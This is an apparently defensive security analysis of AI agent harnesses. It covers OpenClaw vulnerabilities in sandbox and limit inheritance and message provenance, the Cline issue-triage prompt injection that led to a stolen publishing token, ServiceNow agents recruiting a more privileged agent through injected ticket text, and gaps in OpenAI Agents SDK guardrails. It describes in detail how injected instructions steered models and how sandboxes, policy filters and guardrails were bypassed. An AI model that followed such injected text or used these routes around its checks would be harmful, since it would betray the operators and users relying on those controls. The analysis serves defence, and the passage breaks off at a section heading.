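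The naming call's test checks only that the parameters include the right timeout, so it would pass with or without `disableTools`. Neither the test nor the documentation shows whether the naming call had tools in the April 2026 version or any other.

If the naming call did have tools, it inherited more permissions than it needed, but it did not bypass the policy filter. The filter is part of the runner, so the call could have done only what the default agent could do. That is still far too much for a call that reads the last 15 messages, which may quote a web page or a stranger's email, just after the user has left the session and is no longer watching. The test also shows that the call inherits the agent's time limit. The call normally gets 15 seconds, but if an administrator has given agents 500 seconds because a local model is slow, the naming call gets the same. This is reasonable for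 a slow model, but a run with tools could do a lot in that time. OpenCode, by contrast, ships its title agent with a policy that denies every action, although a user's rule can partly undo it.

By version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw had made a timestamp the default file name. The later edition of OpenClaw's *Session Memory Hook* says this was because users on chat services were waiting for `/new` and `/reset` to finish. The change also removes the problem for most users, as a timestamp doesn't need a model call. Anyone who turns on the `llmSlug` option still gets the naming call, with the same uncertainty about its tools.

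### Tools added after the policy filter

The runner's policy filter only protects a call if nothing adds tools afterwards. In CVE-2026-44998, something did.

OpenClaw can load extra tools from bundled servers. Some of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents, and others use the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which lets a program answer questions about source code. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), OpenClaw could add these tools to an agent's list after the policy had filtered the core tools. A bundled tool could then remain available even though the policy would have denied it.

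Suppose an operator wants a subagent that answers questions about support tickets. The policy allows it only to read files and search tickets. A bundled MCP server offers one tool for searching tickets and another for deleting them.

| Step | Before version 2026.4.20 | From version 2026.4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect core tools | `read`, `write`, `exec`, `message` | `read`, `write`, `exec`, `message` |
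| Filter core tools by policy | `read` | `read` |
| Collect bundled tools | `search_tickets`, `delete_ticket` | `search_tickets`, `delete_ticket` |
| Filter bundled tools by policy | No such step | `search_tickets` |
| Merge the lists | `read`, `search_tickets`, `delete_ticket` | `read`, `search_tickets` |

In the older version, the subagent can delete tickets. The policy was correct, and the filter applied it properly to every tool it received. OpenClaw's description of its tool pipeline would not have helped an operator find the gap, because it places the filter after all the tool sources it lists but doesn't list bundled servers.

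The flaw affected tool profiles, explicit allow and deny lists, tools reserved for the owner, and the tool policies for sandboxes and subagents. It mattered only to operators who had a bundled server and a policy that should have restricted one of the server's tools. GitLab rates it medium severity (5.2 out of 10) and notes that it did not let an outsider take over the gateway.

According to the developers' account, which Corgea reproduces, OpenClaw now applies all of these policies to the bundled tools before merging them into the list that normal runs and compaction use. This wording implies that compaction has its own tool list in OpenClaw. Before the repair, a call made only to write a summary could therefore carry a tool that the operator had forbidden to the whole agent. The advisory doesn't explain whether the dispatcher would have executed a request for that tool during compaction.

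The second filter closes the known gap, but a developer who later adds a third source of tools will have to remember to filter that one too. It would be safer to merge all the tools first and filter them once, then have the dispatcher check the policy again when the model requests a tool. OpenClaw's current documentation describes a design closer to this, in which a final allow and deny policy and a sandbox policy apply to MCP tools before the request goes to the model provider.

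A strict late filter can remove all of an MCP server's tools even when the server loads successfully, so the operator sees a working server with no tools. OpenClaw's diagnostic command, `openclaw doctor`, detects this. Without a clear explanation, an operator might loosen the policy until the tools appear.

### Sandboxed parents and unsandboxed children

When an agent starts another session, the harness has to carry over limits that are not in the tool list. The most important of these in OpenClaw is the sandbox. When it is on, shell commands run in a container and the file tools work only inside that container; otherwise, both run directly on the host, the machine where the gateway runs.

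One OpenClaw installation can have several agents with different settings. For example, an operator might keep an unsandboxed agent for personal use and a sandboxed one for a group chat open to strangers, because someone there may persuade the agent to do something harmful.

OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026) records that before version 2026.3.1, a sandboxed session could start a child session under a different agent whose sandbox was off, because OpenClaw did not check the child's setting against the parent's. In the example, the group-chat agent could delegate a task to the personal agent, which would run it on the host. OSV gives the flaw a severity score of 7.7 (high). An attacker first needed influence over a sandboxed session, which is the situation the sandbox is meant to contain.

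Version 2026.3.1 enforces sandbox inheritance, so a child of a sandboxed session can't leave the sandbox by running under another agent. A parent can also request a sandboxed child by setting `sandbox` to `require` in `sessions_spawn`. That option is useful when the parent is working as intended, but it could not have fixed the flaw, because a parent under an attacker's influence would leave it out.

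OpenCode's developers had to let some subagents do more than the agents that started them. OpenClaw applies its sandbox to the whole task without such exceptions, which is the right choice for a sandbox.

The next release fixed the same gap in a second runtime. `sessions_spawn` can start external coding agents as well as ordinary subagents, using the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a standard for connecting to such agents. According to GitLab's *GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3* (2026), a sandboxed session could use this option to start an ACP runtime on the host. GitLab scores this flaw 8, which is also high.

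The developers could not fix this by passing the sandbox on, because the ACP runtime runs on the host and has no sandbox to inherit. From version 2026.3.2, OpenClaw refuses to start an ACP session when the parent is sandboxed. It also refuses any ACP request that sets `sandbox` to `require`, because it cannot meet that requirement. In a copy of OpenClaw's code, the check treats the parent as sandboxed if either the caller's own record or a fresh lookup of the session's status shows that it is. The error message suggests using an ordinary subagent instead. Sandboxed agents therefore lose access to external coding agents. This is an extreme case of attenuation, in which the harness must withhold an authority entirely because it cannot pass on a reduced form.

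The refusal did not cover OpenClaw's chat command `/acp spawn`, which does the same thing as the `sessions_spawn` tool. Vulners' *Sandboxed /acp spawn requests could initialize host ACP sessions* reports that the command started the ACP runtime directly and skipped the check that `sessions_spawn` already had.

### Limits on depth, number and targets

A sandbox limits what one session can do. OpenClaw has further limits on how a subagent may create and manage other sessions:

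- depth, or how many generations of children may descend from the original session
- the number of children a session may have active at once
- control scope, or which sessions a subagent may manage
- the agents under which it may start a child

Before version 2026.4.22, a restricted subagent could start an ACP child that inherited none of these, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026). For example, suppose an operator limits depth to two generations. The user's session starts a subagent, the first generation, and the subagent starts an ACP child, which should be the last. If the harness has no record of the child's depth and treats it as a new session, the count restarts from zero. The child can then start two more generations, and any ACP session among them can reset the count again.

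Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41222* (2026) describes the repair. When OpenClaw starts an ACP session, it now works out the child's limits and stores them with the child. It enforces the maximum depth and the cap on active children, and applies the inherited control scope. The limits must be stored because the harness needs them again when the child tries to start its own session. The account doesn't list a separate step for the permitted target agents, which are presumably among the stored limits.

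This flaw is modest in severity because the child gained the ability to spawn more sessions and manage others, but not direct access to the host. OSV scores it 2.3 and Positive Technologies 5.3 under the same scoring system. The scores differ only because the two disagree on whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the target's set-up. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026) dates the advisory to 4 May, about two months after the ACP sandbox advisory.

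OSV's *CVE-2026-35662* records an earlier, separate failure to enforce control scope. Before version 2026.3.22, OpenClaw did not check it when a subagent sent a message. A leaf subagent, which may not manage children, could therefore message child sessions outside its scope. The session's recorded limit was correct, but the code for sending messages did not check it.

### Why the gap returned at each new entry point

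The advisories describe what was missing but not why, though together they suggest a likely cause. A new session in OpenClaw takes its settings from the agent or runtime it will run under. This is correct when a person starts the session, but when another session starts it, the parent's limits must also apply, and the code for each entry point had to add them separately. `sessions_spawn` did not add them for children under other agents. After the developers fixed that, the ACP option had the same gap, and then the chat command did. The ACP route still lacked the limits on depth, number and targets seven weeks after it gained its sandbox check.

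Nothing fails visibly when a developer forgets this step. A session without a sandbox setting runs on the host, and it works better than a sandboxed one because no command hits a restriction. A session without a depth limit starts child sessions without error. Ordinary testing finds features that don't work, so it would miss these omissions.

The names of the limits may have contributed to the vulnerability. The advisory on CVE-2026-44997 calls them "subagent-only constraints". To the operator, an ACP child is effectively a subagent, because an agent started it to do part of a task, but the code treated it as a different kind of session. A limit on whatever a task starts should apply regardless of the child's runtime.

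Open WebUI's developers could put one check immediately before the request to the provider, because every model call has to pass that point. Session limits need a similar check when a session is created. One function could create every session, whatever the route or runtime, and refuse to do so without a description of the parent's limits. A developer who added a new route and left out the description would then see an error in the first test. For a session that a person starts directly, the function would need an explicit statement that there is no parent, and only trusted code should be able to make that statement.

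OpenClaw's *Session tools* describes a controlled path for spawning sessions, which enforces the parent's tool policy, sandbox, concurrency limits and time limit. Persistent sessions that appear in the user's dashboard also use this path. The description matches the rule that the earlier advisories called for, but it can't establish that every other route now leads to the same code.

### Messages with no record of who wrote them

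Limiting a session's tools does not help much if it can prompt a less restricted session to act for it. OpenClaw's agents can message each other's sessions with a tool called `sessions_send`. The earliest advisory considered here, GitLab's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645* (2026), concerns how the harness stored those messages.

Model providers require each message to have a role, such as "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model, but they offer no role for another agent. OpenClaw stored a message from another session under the role "user" and kept no record of its origin, so the receiving model, and any code that later read the transcript, could not distinguish it from something the user had typed.

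For example, a research session might read a hostile instruction on a stranger's web page and pass it on in a message to the main session. The instruction, which entered the research session as a tool result, would then appear in the main session as a request from the user. Miggo's *GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645*, a copy of the full advisory, describes this as a confused-deputy problem, which is most serious where a workflow treats the role "user" as sufficient proof of authority. GitLab rates the flaw 7.1 (high), almost entirely because of what it could change rather than what it could reveal.

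The developers fixed it in version 2026.2.13 by adding a provenance label. OpenClaw's *fix* shows how the label travels:

1. The sending tool attaches a record that marks the message as coming from another session. The record also has fields for the source session, the chat channel and the tool.
2. The harness saves the record with the message. The role remains "user", because providers would not accept a new one.
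3. When the harness rebuilds the conversation for the model, it puts a short marker in front of the text that identifies it as a message between sessions and gives the source.

One test added with the fix stores a forwarded instruction with such a record, rebuilds the history and checks that the model's copy contains the marker and the source session. The developers also changed the code that reads transcripts and saves memories, so it no longer treats these messages as the user's own words.

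The stored label offers stronger protection than the marker because code can read the label and refuse to act on a message that did not come from a person. The marker is only text in a prompt, and a model may still follow the instruction after it. For operators who could not upgrade, the advisory recommended restricting `sessions_send` and not relying on the role alone to decide what a message may authorise.

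A label is also reliable only if the system controls who can write it. Vulners' *Gateway chat.send ACP-only provenance guard could be bypassed by client identity spoofing* describes a later flaw in OpenClaw, which reserved certain provenance fields for ACP clients but relied on clients to identify themselves when they connected. An ordinary logged-in client could claim to be an ACP client and fill in the reserved fields. Open WebUI had a similar flaw that let callers set its internal bypass flag through the request URL. In both cases, the server acted on values that only its own code should have been able to set.

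Agents can also run OpenClaw's command-line program from the shell, and a message sent that way could look like the operator's. The program now refuses to send messages, or to create sessions with an initial task, when a marker in the shell's environment indicates that an agent's shell started it. According to OpenClaw, the marker prevents accidental loss of attribution but does not provide authentication or isolation from other programs on the same account.

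### Whose authority a child session uses

Recording that a message came from a person does not identify the person. An OpenClaw agent in a group chat may receive instructions from an owner and a guest during the same turn, then start a child session to do some of the work. If the child session always ran with the owner's authority, the guest could use the agent to do things only the owner is allowed to do.

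Under OpenClaw's later rule, the tools for managing sessions accept the verified identity of the person who made the request. The agent must supply one if several people have steered the turn, but can omit it if only one person is involved. The requester's authority determines which sessions the agent can reach and how the child runs. OpenClaw rejects anyone who is unknown or whose access has been revoked.

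This rule limits a child by a person's rights as well as by its parent session's settings. The flaws in `sessions_spawn` all involved the parent's limits, and a harness could have fixed them all and still let a guest's request run with the owner's rights.

The weak point is that the model chooses whom to name. OpenClaw verifies the identity, but its documentation does not describe any check that the named person asked for the task. A guest who convinces the model that a request is on the owner's behalf might get a child with the owner's authority. A stricter rule would give the child only the rights shared by everyone who influenced the turn. This would be safer but less convenient, because an owner's request would carry fewer rights whenever a guest joined the conversation.

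OpenClaw is more careful about authority when a child session returns its result to the parent. If an owner starts a follow-up task in a child session, the child's result can let the parent continue work that the owner already authorised, including with plugin tools reserved for owners. The child does not become an owner, and the harness does not treat its text as a user's instruction. The retained authority ends if the user sends a new message, the owner loses owner status, the conversation changes or the gateway restarts.

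Two defaults make the rule restrict less than an operator might expect. By default, sessions outside a sandbox can read, search and message sessions across all agents on the gateway, which can expose other users' transcripts. An operator who runs OpenClaw for several people should narrow that setting. Scheduled jobs and plugin runs without a human participant also keep their earlier access rules by default. A housekeeping run that the harness starts by itself, such as the one that names a saved session, has no human participant either, so a rule based on the requester would probably not restrict it.

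## Cline: an issue-sorting call that could run commands

It is unclear whether OpenClaw's session-naming call ever had tools, but a model run that sorted bug reports for Cline, an open-source coding agent, did. In January 2026 someone took over that run, and evidence connects the takeover to the theft of a credential for publishing Cline's software.

Cline's developers host its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a public bug report or request). On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow, an automated job that GitHub runs on a temporary machine, to triage new issues. Each new issue started a run of Claude Code through Claude Code Action, Anthropic's component for GitHub workflows. The workflow put the issue's title into the prompt and asked the model to act as a first responder.

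In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026), the security researcher who found the flaw, reports that the run could use a shell, fetch web pages, search the web, and read, write, edit and search files. These are roughly the tools a coding agent needs to write software. The developers had also changed a setting so that any GitHub user could start a run, including people with no rights over the project.

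Sorting issues is housekeeping for a project rather than a single session. Cline used an agent run for it, though one model call might have been enough. The workflow and Claude Code Action together served as the harness.

### From an issue title to a release credential

A reviewer would probably first check the workflow's permissions, which only let it read the repository and write to issues, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). Khan thought the only secret directly exposed was the key used to pay for the model calls. But a shell command on the machine running the workflow could also reach the project's build cache.

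A build cache stores files that many jobs need, such as software libraries, so that each job doesn't have to download them again. On GitHub, every workflow that runs on a project's main branch can use that branch's cache, even if the workflow's definition never mentions caching. Cline's triage workflow and the workflow that published its nightly test version both ran on the main branch. The nightly workflow used libraries from the cache without checking them. GitHub doesn't let a job alter a saved entry, but it deletes old entries when space runs out, and a job can then save different ones in their place. Anyone who controlled the triage run's shell could therefore influence what code the nightly release ran.

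The nightly workflow held three publishing tokens. Two were for marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension, and one was for npm, the public registry from which developers install Cline's command-line program. These tokens could also publish full releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for nightly and full releases. Full releases were therefore exposed even though their own workflow did not use the cache.

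The workflow's stated permissions did not include publishing, but the triage run had a way to gain that permission because it could execute commands and shared storage with a more trusted job.

### Report, misuse and repair

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow. |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email. |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline and receives only a ticket number. |
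| 28 January | An unknown person opens an issue that takes over the triage run. |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Within 30 minutes, Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing its tokens. |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing token. |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses a stolen npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. |
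| 17 February, from 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes version 2.4.0, marks 2.3.0 as deprecated and revokes the token. |

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) dates the start of the attack to 28 January, twelve days before Khan disclosed the flaw, and places only the use of the stolen token after the disclosure. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the usual account, in which an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure, which makes the disclosure look like the cause. Bargury thinks the attacker found a copy of Cline's repository in which Khan had been testing the flaw, and Khan confirmed that this copy had been public.

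Khan is less certain that the attacker got in through the triage run, though he calls it the most obvious path. He also found suspicious failures in the nightly release between 31 January and 3 February, which fit Bargury's dates. The link between the hijacked run and the stolen token is an inference, but a fairly strong one.

By 9 February, the tokens had already been stolen, so removing the workflow was not enough and the tokens had to be revoked. Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its developers had checked npm's page of tokens for the organisation, but it showed none, omitting the exposed token. Khan had even forwarded a message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials.

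The unauthorised version differed from the previous release only by an added script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. It was available for about eight hours, and *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of people who installed it is unknown, because automated systems also download packages. Cline's editor extensions, which have millions of installations, were not affected.

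Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. That rating fits what happened, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but whoever held the token could have published something far worse.

Cline also removed caching from the workflows that publish releases. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), Cline moved npm publishing to OIDC, in which GitHub confirms the identity of each workflow run, so the project no longer needs a stored token. This makes it harder to steal a token and reuse it weeks later. It would not stop an attacker who controlled the code inside a release run, because GitHub would confirm that run's identity too, so removing the cache is at least as important.

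### What sorting an issue requires

To sort an issue, a model needs the issue's text and a list of labels, and it needs to return one label. It does not need a shell, files, web access or a GitHub token. A workflow could do the job like this:

1. It sends the model the issue's text and the list of labels, with no tools attached.
2. Ordinary code compares the reply with the list. If the reply isn't an exact match, the code uses a default label such as "needs review".
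3. The code adds the label to the issue that started the run. It takes the issue's number from GitHub, not from the model.

This would have cut the chain at the shell:

| Link in the chain | Cline's workflow | Label-only call |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text reaches the model | Yes | Yes |
| The model can run commands | Yes, through the shell | No |
| The run can affect the build cache | Yes, through those commands | No |
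| The nightly release trusts the cache | Yes | Yes, but the model cannot affect the cache |
| Nightly tokens can publish full releases | Yes | Yes, but the model has no path to them |

The last two weaknesses would still need repair, because another job could expose them.

Injected text could still make the model choose the wrong label. In most projects, a maintainer would notice and correct it. But in some projects, certain labels start other jobs, such as a coding agent that attempts a fix, so the list should leave those labels out.

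Cline could instead have stopped strangers from starting the run, but the reason to automate triage is to handle strangers' issues. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches by running attacks on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. The tests used pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded. A filter stopped all nine by refusing to serve anyone but trusted authors. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the four attacks that stole credentials. Of the five that still worked, four distorted the model's judgement of the code and one ran up the bill for model calls.

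Those four matter more when a model reviews code than when it picks a label. In one of them, a proposed change added a flawed security function and a file with instructions to ignore that kind of flaw. The harness loaded the file as if the project's owner had written it, and the reviewing model followed the instructions. Limiting the model to a fixed list of verdicts would not have helped, because the list would have included "approve", as it does for an approval model.

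Choosing a more resistant model is not a reliable substitute for removing tools. Isbarov and colleagues delivered four credential and judgement attacks through issue or pull-request text, and none worked on any of the three Claude models they tested, including the small Haiku 4.5. Yet Claude Opus 4.5, the model in Cline's workflow, followed the instructions Khan injected into an issue title in every test he ran. Khan's attack was worded differently, and Isbarov and colleagues ran each of theirs only five times. They calculate that an attack that fails five times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 43%.

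### Triage that searches the code

Cline wanted the model to give a helpful first response to an issue, not just a label. Such a response might identify the file that causes a crash or point out that a recent change already fixes it. To do that, the model has to search the code, which it can't do if it receives only the issue's text.

But searching the code does not require a shell. A separate step could read and search the project's files without being able to run commands, change anything or fetch web pages. It would pass its notes to the labelling call, which could still return only a label from the list. The notes might repeat injected text, so the workflow should handle them as cautiously as the issue itself. Khan similarly advised Cline to remove the shell and the writing and editing tools, and to keep file reading and the few GitHub commands that triage needs.

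GitHub now offers this separation as a product called GitHub Agentic Workflows. The agent works in a sandbox with read-only GitHub tools and no secrets. It proposes changes, and a separate stage checks them and applies the approved ones. GitHub suggests issue triage as one use.

A read-only step is safe only if it can't read any secrets. By default, GitHub's standard component for copying a repository onto the machine leaves the workflow's access token in the copied folder. Isbarov and colleagues turned this off with a one-line setting. The change blocked three of the nine attacks and did not interfere with any of their five ordinary tasks.

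Replies to users are harder to limit than labels, because they are free text that appears under the project's name. A maintainer could approve each draft, or the model could choose from a set of prepared answers.

Some triage requires running code, for example to reproduce a bug. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, restricting tools broke one of the five ordinary tasks, which needed the shell. Triage that runs code belongs on an isolated machine with no credentials and no cache in common with the release process, preferably after a maintainer has read the issue.

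### How common the configuration was

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) report the largest count, in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. They examined 13,392 workflows with at least one AI component, from 10,792 repositories. Their program traced whether an outsider's text could reach a model and then influence either the model's tools or a later script. It flagged 519 workflows, and they confirmed by hand that 496 were exploitable, about 3.7% of those examined. In 429 of these, the text came from an issue's title or body, as it did at Cline. In 307, the text could lead to shell commands or other tool use.

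Cline's particular set-up was much rarer. Claude Code Action appeared in 5,212 workflows but in only 13 of the confirmed cases, probably because it blocks users without write access unless a developer opts out, as Cline's developer did. Only 21 of the 1,033 components that Wang and colleagues analysed could check who had started a run.

Workflow developers seldom add their own checks. The program found 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could have had an effect if nothing blocked it. An effective check blocked it in 362 of them. The component supplied a check in 335 of those 362, and the workflow's developers had written one in only 56, with some workflows having both. A safe default in a widely used component therefore protects far more projects than advice to their developers does.

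The figure of 496 is probably too low. Wang and colleagues reviewed 400 alerts raised only by other scanners and found 13 real flaws that their own program had missed. The number of workflows that use these components may also have grown. In September 2026, a GitHub search by Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files mentioning Claude Code Action, 2,200 mentioning OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 mentioning Google's. The counts are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues excluded copied repositories. The later search also did not test whether the workflows were safe.

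In most of the confirmed cases, 393 in all, the workflow used a GitHub component that makes a plain model call rather than running an agent. The call has no tools, so the risk comes from how the next script handles the model's reply. GitHub's own template for summarising new issues inserted the model's summary directly into a shell command, so the shell could run part of the summary as an instruction. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary as a variable, which the shell treats as data. Wang and colleagues still found the old version in 93 of the workflows their program flagged.

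A fixed list prevents this problem for labels, because the script receives only text the developer wrote. But the check has to cover everything the model returns. Google published an example workflow that sent Gemini a batch of issues and asked for each issue's number and labels. The workflow checked the labels but not the numbers, so text in one issue could change the labels on another. More than 100 workflows had adopted the example or a close variant before Google corrected it. A workflow that handles issues in batches should accept only the issue numbers it sent.

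## ServiceNow: a routing step that picked a more powerful agent

Cline's triage run was dangerous because it had a shell. In a case described by the security company AppOmni in November 2025, the agent that read a stranger's text had no tool that could do the damage, but the harness picked another agent that had one.

ServiceNow sells software for running organisations' internal services, including the tickets employees file to report faults. Its Now Assist product includes ready-made AI agents that read and update those tickets. Aaron Costello, then a senior researcher at AppOmni, found that text in a ticket could lead one agent to recruit another. The recruited agent acted with the permissions of the person who had started the session, not those of the ticket's author.

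### How one agent finds another

Now Assist agents can share a task even if no developer has put them in a workflow together. Costello describes two background components that make this possible. The ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks, and the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent when the ReAct Engine needs one. According to ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents*, an agent that runs into difficulty requests help from the Orchestrator. If a workflow has more than the ideal 8 to 10 agents available, another step first narrows the list.

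ServiceNow's *Configure Now Assist AI agents* explains that a model automatically writes a description of each agent's abilities from its role, instructions and tool descriptions. The Orchestrator presumably compares these descriptions with the task to choose an agent. If so, one auxiliary call describes the agents and another picks among them, and the Orchestrator can easily find an agent with a powerful, well-described tool for any task that needs it, including one that an attacker has injected.

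Costello's report and ServiceNow's documentation give these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Both models on offer in 2025 supported discovery | Agents could recruit other agents |
| Team | Agents deployed to the same chat assistant join the same team | The Orchestrator can choose any discoverable agent in that team |
| Discoverable | On when an administrator publishes an agent | Other agents on the team can recruit it |
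| Identity | The person who started the session | The chosen agent has that person's rights |
| Override for supervised tools | Off | Tools set to wait for approval still wait |

An administrator could therefore connect two agents just by publishing them to the same assistant, and the labels gave little indication of this. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, from May 2025, defines a discoverable agent as one that the assistant invokes when the agent matches something a user has said. The definition doesn't mention that another agent could invoke it too. On the setup page, ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, administrators choose which chat assistants may invoke the agent, but the page doesn't mention teams.

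### A ticket that recruited a second agent

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises incident tickets by reading and summarising them. The other manages records and can read, create and update tickets and similar items. Costello also created an ordinary account that could open tickets but not read other people's.

From that account, Costello opened a ticket whose description contained an instruction to copy a restricted ticket's contents into it. The request then went through these steps:

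1. The administrator asked the categorising agent to handle the new ticket.
2. That agent read the description and followed the instruction, but had no tool for updating a ticket.
3. The Orchestrator found the record-management agent, which did.
4. The record-management agent read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the new one, using the administrator's rights.
5. The ordinary account opened its own ticket and read the copied text.

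ServiceNow's access rules worked correctly at every step. The ordinary account could not open the restricted ticket, and the administrator could. But the Orchestrator chose the second agent without any check on whether the administrator's request called for it. This is another example of a confused deputy, except that here the harness also selected the agent that acted as the deputy.

Both agents ran with the administrator's rights, so they differed only in their tools. An administrator who reviewed the categorising agent would have seen a tool for reading tickets and reasonably judged the agent low-risk. With discovery on, however, it could get other agents on its team to use their tools for it. The default limit is 20 tools per agent, according to ServiceNow's reference for administrators, so in a team of ten, an agent with one tool could use up to 180 more through the other nine.

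In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the installation could send mail, to email the contents of records. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. The report describes tests rather than an attack on a customer and gives no success rate, so it shows that the route existed but not how reliably it worked.

### ServiceNow's position and the recommended settings

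ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated the platform's documentation to make this clearer. Costello also described it to The Hacker News (2025) as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

ServiceNow is right that each part did its job. Agents are supposed to help each other, and running them with the user's own rights is safer than giving every agent a powerful account. But that doesn't make the combination acceptable as a default. An administrator may well want the two agents to cooperate, but is unlikely to want someone who can only open tickets to decide when they cooperate.

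AppOmni recommends four measures:

- Run powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, in which a person approves each action.
- Leave the override off, because turning it on can make supervised tools run without approval.
- Put agents in separate teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task.
- Monitor agents for actions that don't fit the original request.

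AppOmni sells a product for the last of these, but the other three need only ServiceNow's own settings.

Supervised mode would have interrupted the test before the record-management agent changed the ticket. Costello says the attack works only when tools run autonomously. ServiceNow's *AiAgent* developer reference lists `copilot` as the default mode for a tool and `autopilot` as the alternative. If `copilot` means supervised and the same default applied in 2025, the discovery settings alone did not make the attack possible, and either ServiceNow or the customer must also have set the tools to run without approval. Supervision still relies on the administrator noticing that a request to categorise a ticket has led to a request to change one.

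Separate teams limit what agents can do even when nobody is watching. If the categorising agent's team has no agent that can write to tickets, the Orchestrator can't recruit one, whatever the ticket contains. But the categorising agent then can't get help with legitimate updates either. An attacker can still use injected text to misuse any agent left on the team, as AppOmni acknowledges.

### Changes to the chosen agent's permissions

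ServiceNow has since made it easier to limit a recruited agent. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, reports that from December 2025 administrators had to configure role masking for agents that run as the invoking user. A role is a set of permissions, and a mask is a list of roles. The agent gets only the listed roles that the user also holds.

ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes how the masks combine when a workflow starts an agent. Suppose an administrator has roles for tickets, payroll and system administration. The workflow's mask allows tickets and payroll, and the agent's mask allows tickets and system administration. The workflow runs with the ticket and payroll roles. The agent gets only the ticket role, a form of attenuation, because the workflow no longer has the system administration role to pass on.

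A mask without the administrator role should stop a recruited agent from making someone an administrator. It would not necessarily stop the ticket test. The record-management agent needs the ticket role for its ordinary work, that role may be enough to read the restricted ticket, and a mask does not limit whose requests the agent uses the role for.

It is also unclear how the masks combine when one agent recruits another through discovery. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* says an agent can take its identity from a parent agent, which suggests the second agent is limited to the roles the first one still has. If the harness instead treats the Orchestrator as having started both agents, the second could get any of the administrator's roles that its own mask allows.

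An administrator can also give an agent its own account, called an AI user, with fixed roles. ServiceNow applies all of those roles, even if the person or workflow that invoked the agent has fewer. This is useful when an agent needs a permission that its users should not have, but it removes the attenuation. A request that a router sends to such an agent gains permissions.

The remaining safeguard is the access control list, which determines who may invoke an agent. In newly activated installations of a 2026 release, ServiceNow denies access to any agent without such a list, but administrators of upgraded installations have to opt in. These lists would not have stopped Costello's test, because the administrator was allowed to invoke both agents. Separate teams and supervised tools are therefore still worthwhile with the newer controls.

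### Guardrail coverage in the OpenAI Agents SDK

Routing also complicates checks on what agents read and do. The OpenAI Agents SDK is a library for building agents that can pass a conversation to one another, a step OpenAI calls a handoff. Developers can add guardrails, checks that can stop a run. A guardrail may itself make an auxiliary call to a small model to classify the text.

OpenAI's current guide, *Guardrails and human review*, states that an agent's input guardrails run only if that agent is first in the chain, and its output guardrails run only if it writes the final answer. Tool guardrails run whenever an agent uses the function tool they are attached to, but they don't cover the handoff itself. *ガードレール*, the Japanese edition of OpenAI's SDK guardrails page, explains that a handoff looks to the model much like a function tool, but the SDK processes it separately. Arcjet, a security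 company that sells a competing product, reviewed OpenAI's documentation in September 2026 and reported the same gap.

Suppose a shop builds a support service with three agents. A reception agent sorts requests, an orders agent looks up purchases, and a refunds agent issues refunds. The developer gives each agent an input guardrail and an output guardrail, adds tool guardrails to both function tools, and requires a person to approve refunds. A customer asks about a late parcel, and the order record contains a note from an outside seller.

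| Step | Checks that run | Checks that do not run |
|---|---|---|
| The reception agent receives the customer's message | Reception agent's input guardrail | None that apply here |
| Reception hands the conversation to orders | None | Orders agent's input guardrail; tool guardrails |
| The orders agent looks up the purchase | That tool's guardrails | None that apply here |
| Orders hands the conversation to refunds | None | Refunds agent's input guardrail; tool guardrails |
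| The refunds agent proposes a payment | That tool's guardrails; human approval | None that apply here |
| The refunds agent replies to the customer | Refunds agent's output guardrail | Output guardrails of the other two agents |

Only two of the six agent-level guardrails run. The reception agent's input guardrail has already checked the customer's message and will not check the seller's note, so it would miss an instruction there to issue a refund. The guardrail on the lookup tool's output could catch it. If that fails, nothing checks the handoff to the refunds agent, and the next check comes when that agent proposes a payment.

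Even the first check may stop a run only after the agent has used tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails* explains that input guardrails run alongside the agent by default to save time. Developers can make the agent wait for the result instead.

Tool guardrails also don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in shell. Human approval applies more widely, including after a handoff. For workflows with several agents, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect. In the example, this protects the payment however the conversation reached the refunds agent. But the tool check has to determine whether the payment is justified, while a check on the handoff could test something simpler, whether a query about a late parcel needs the refunds agent.

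### Choosing a recipient as a grant of authority

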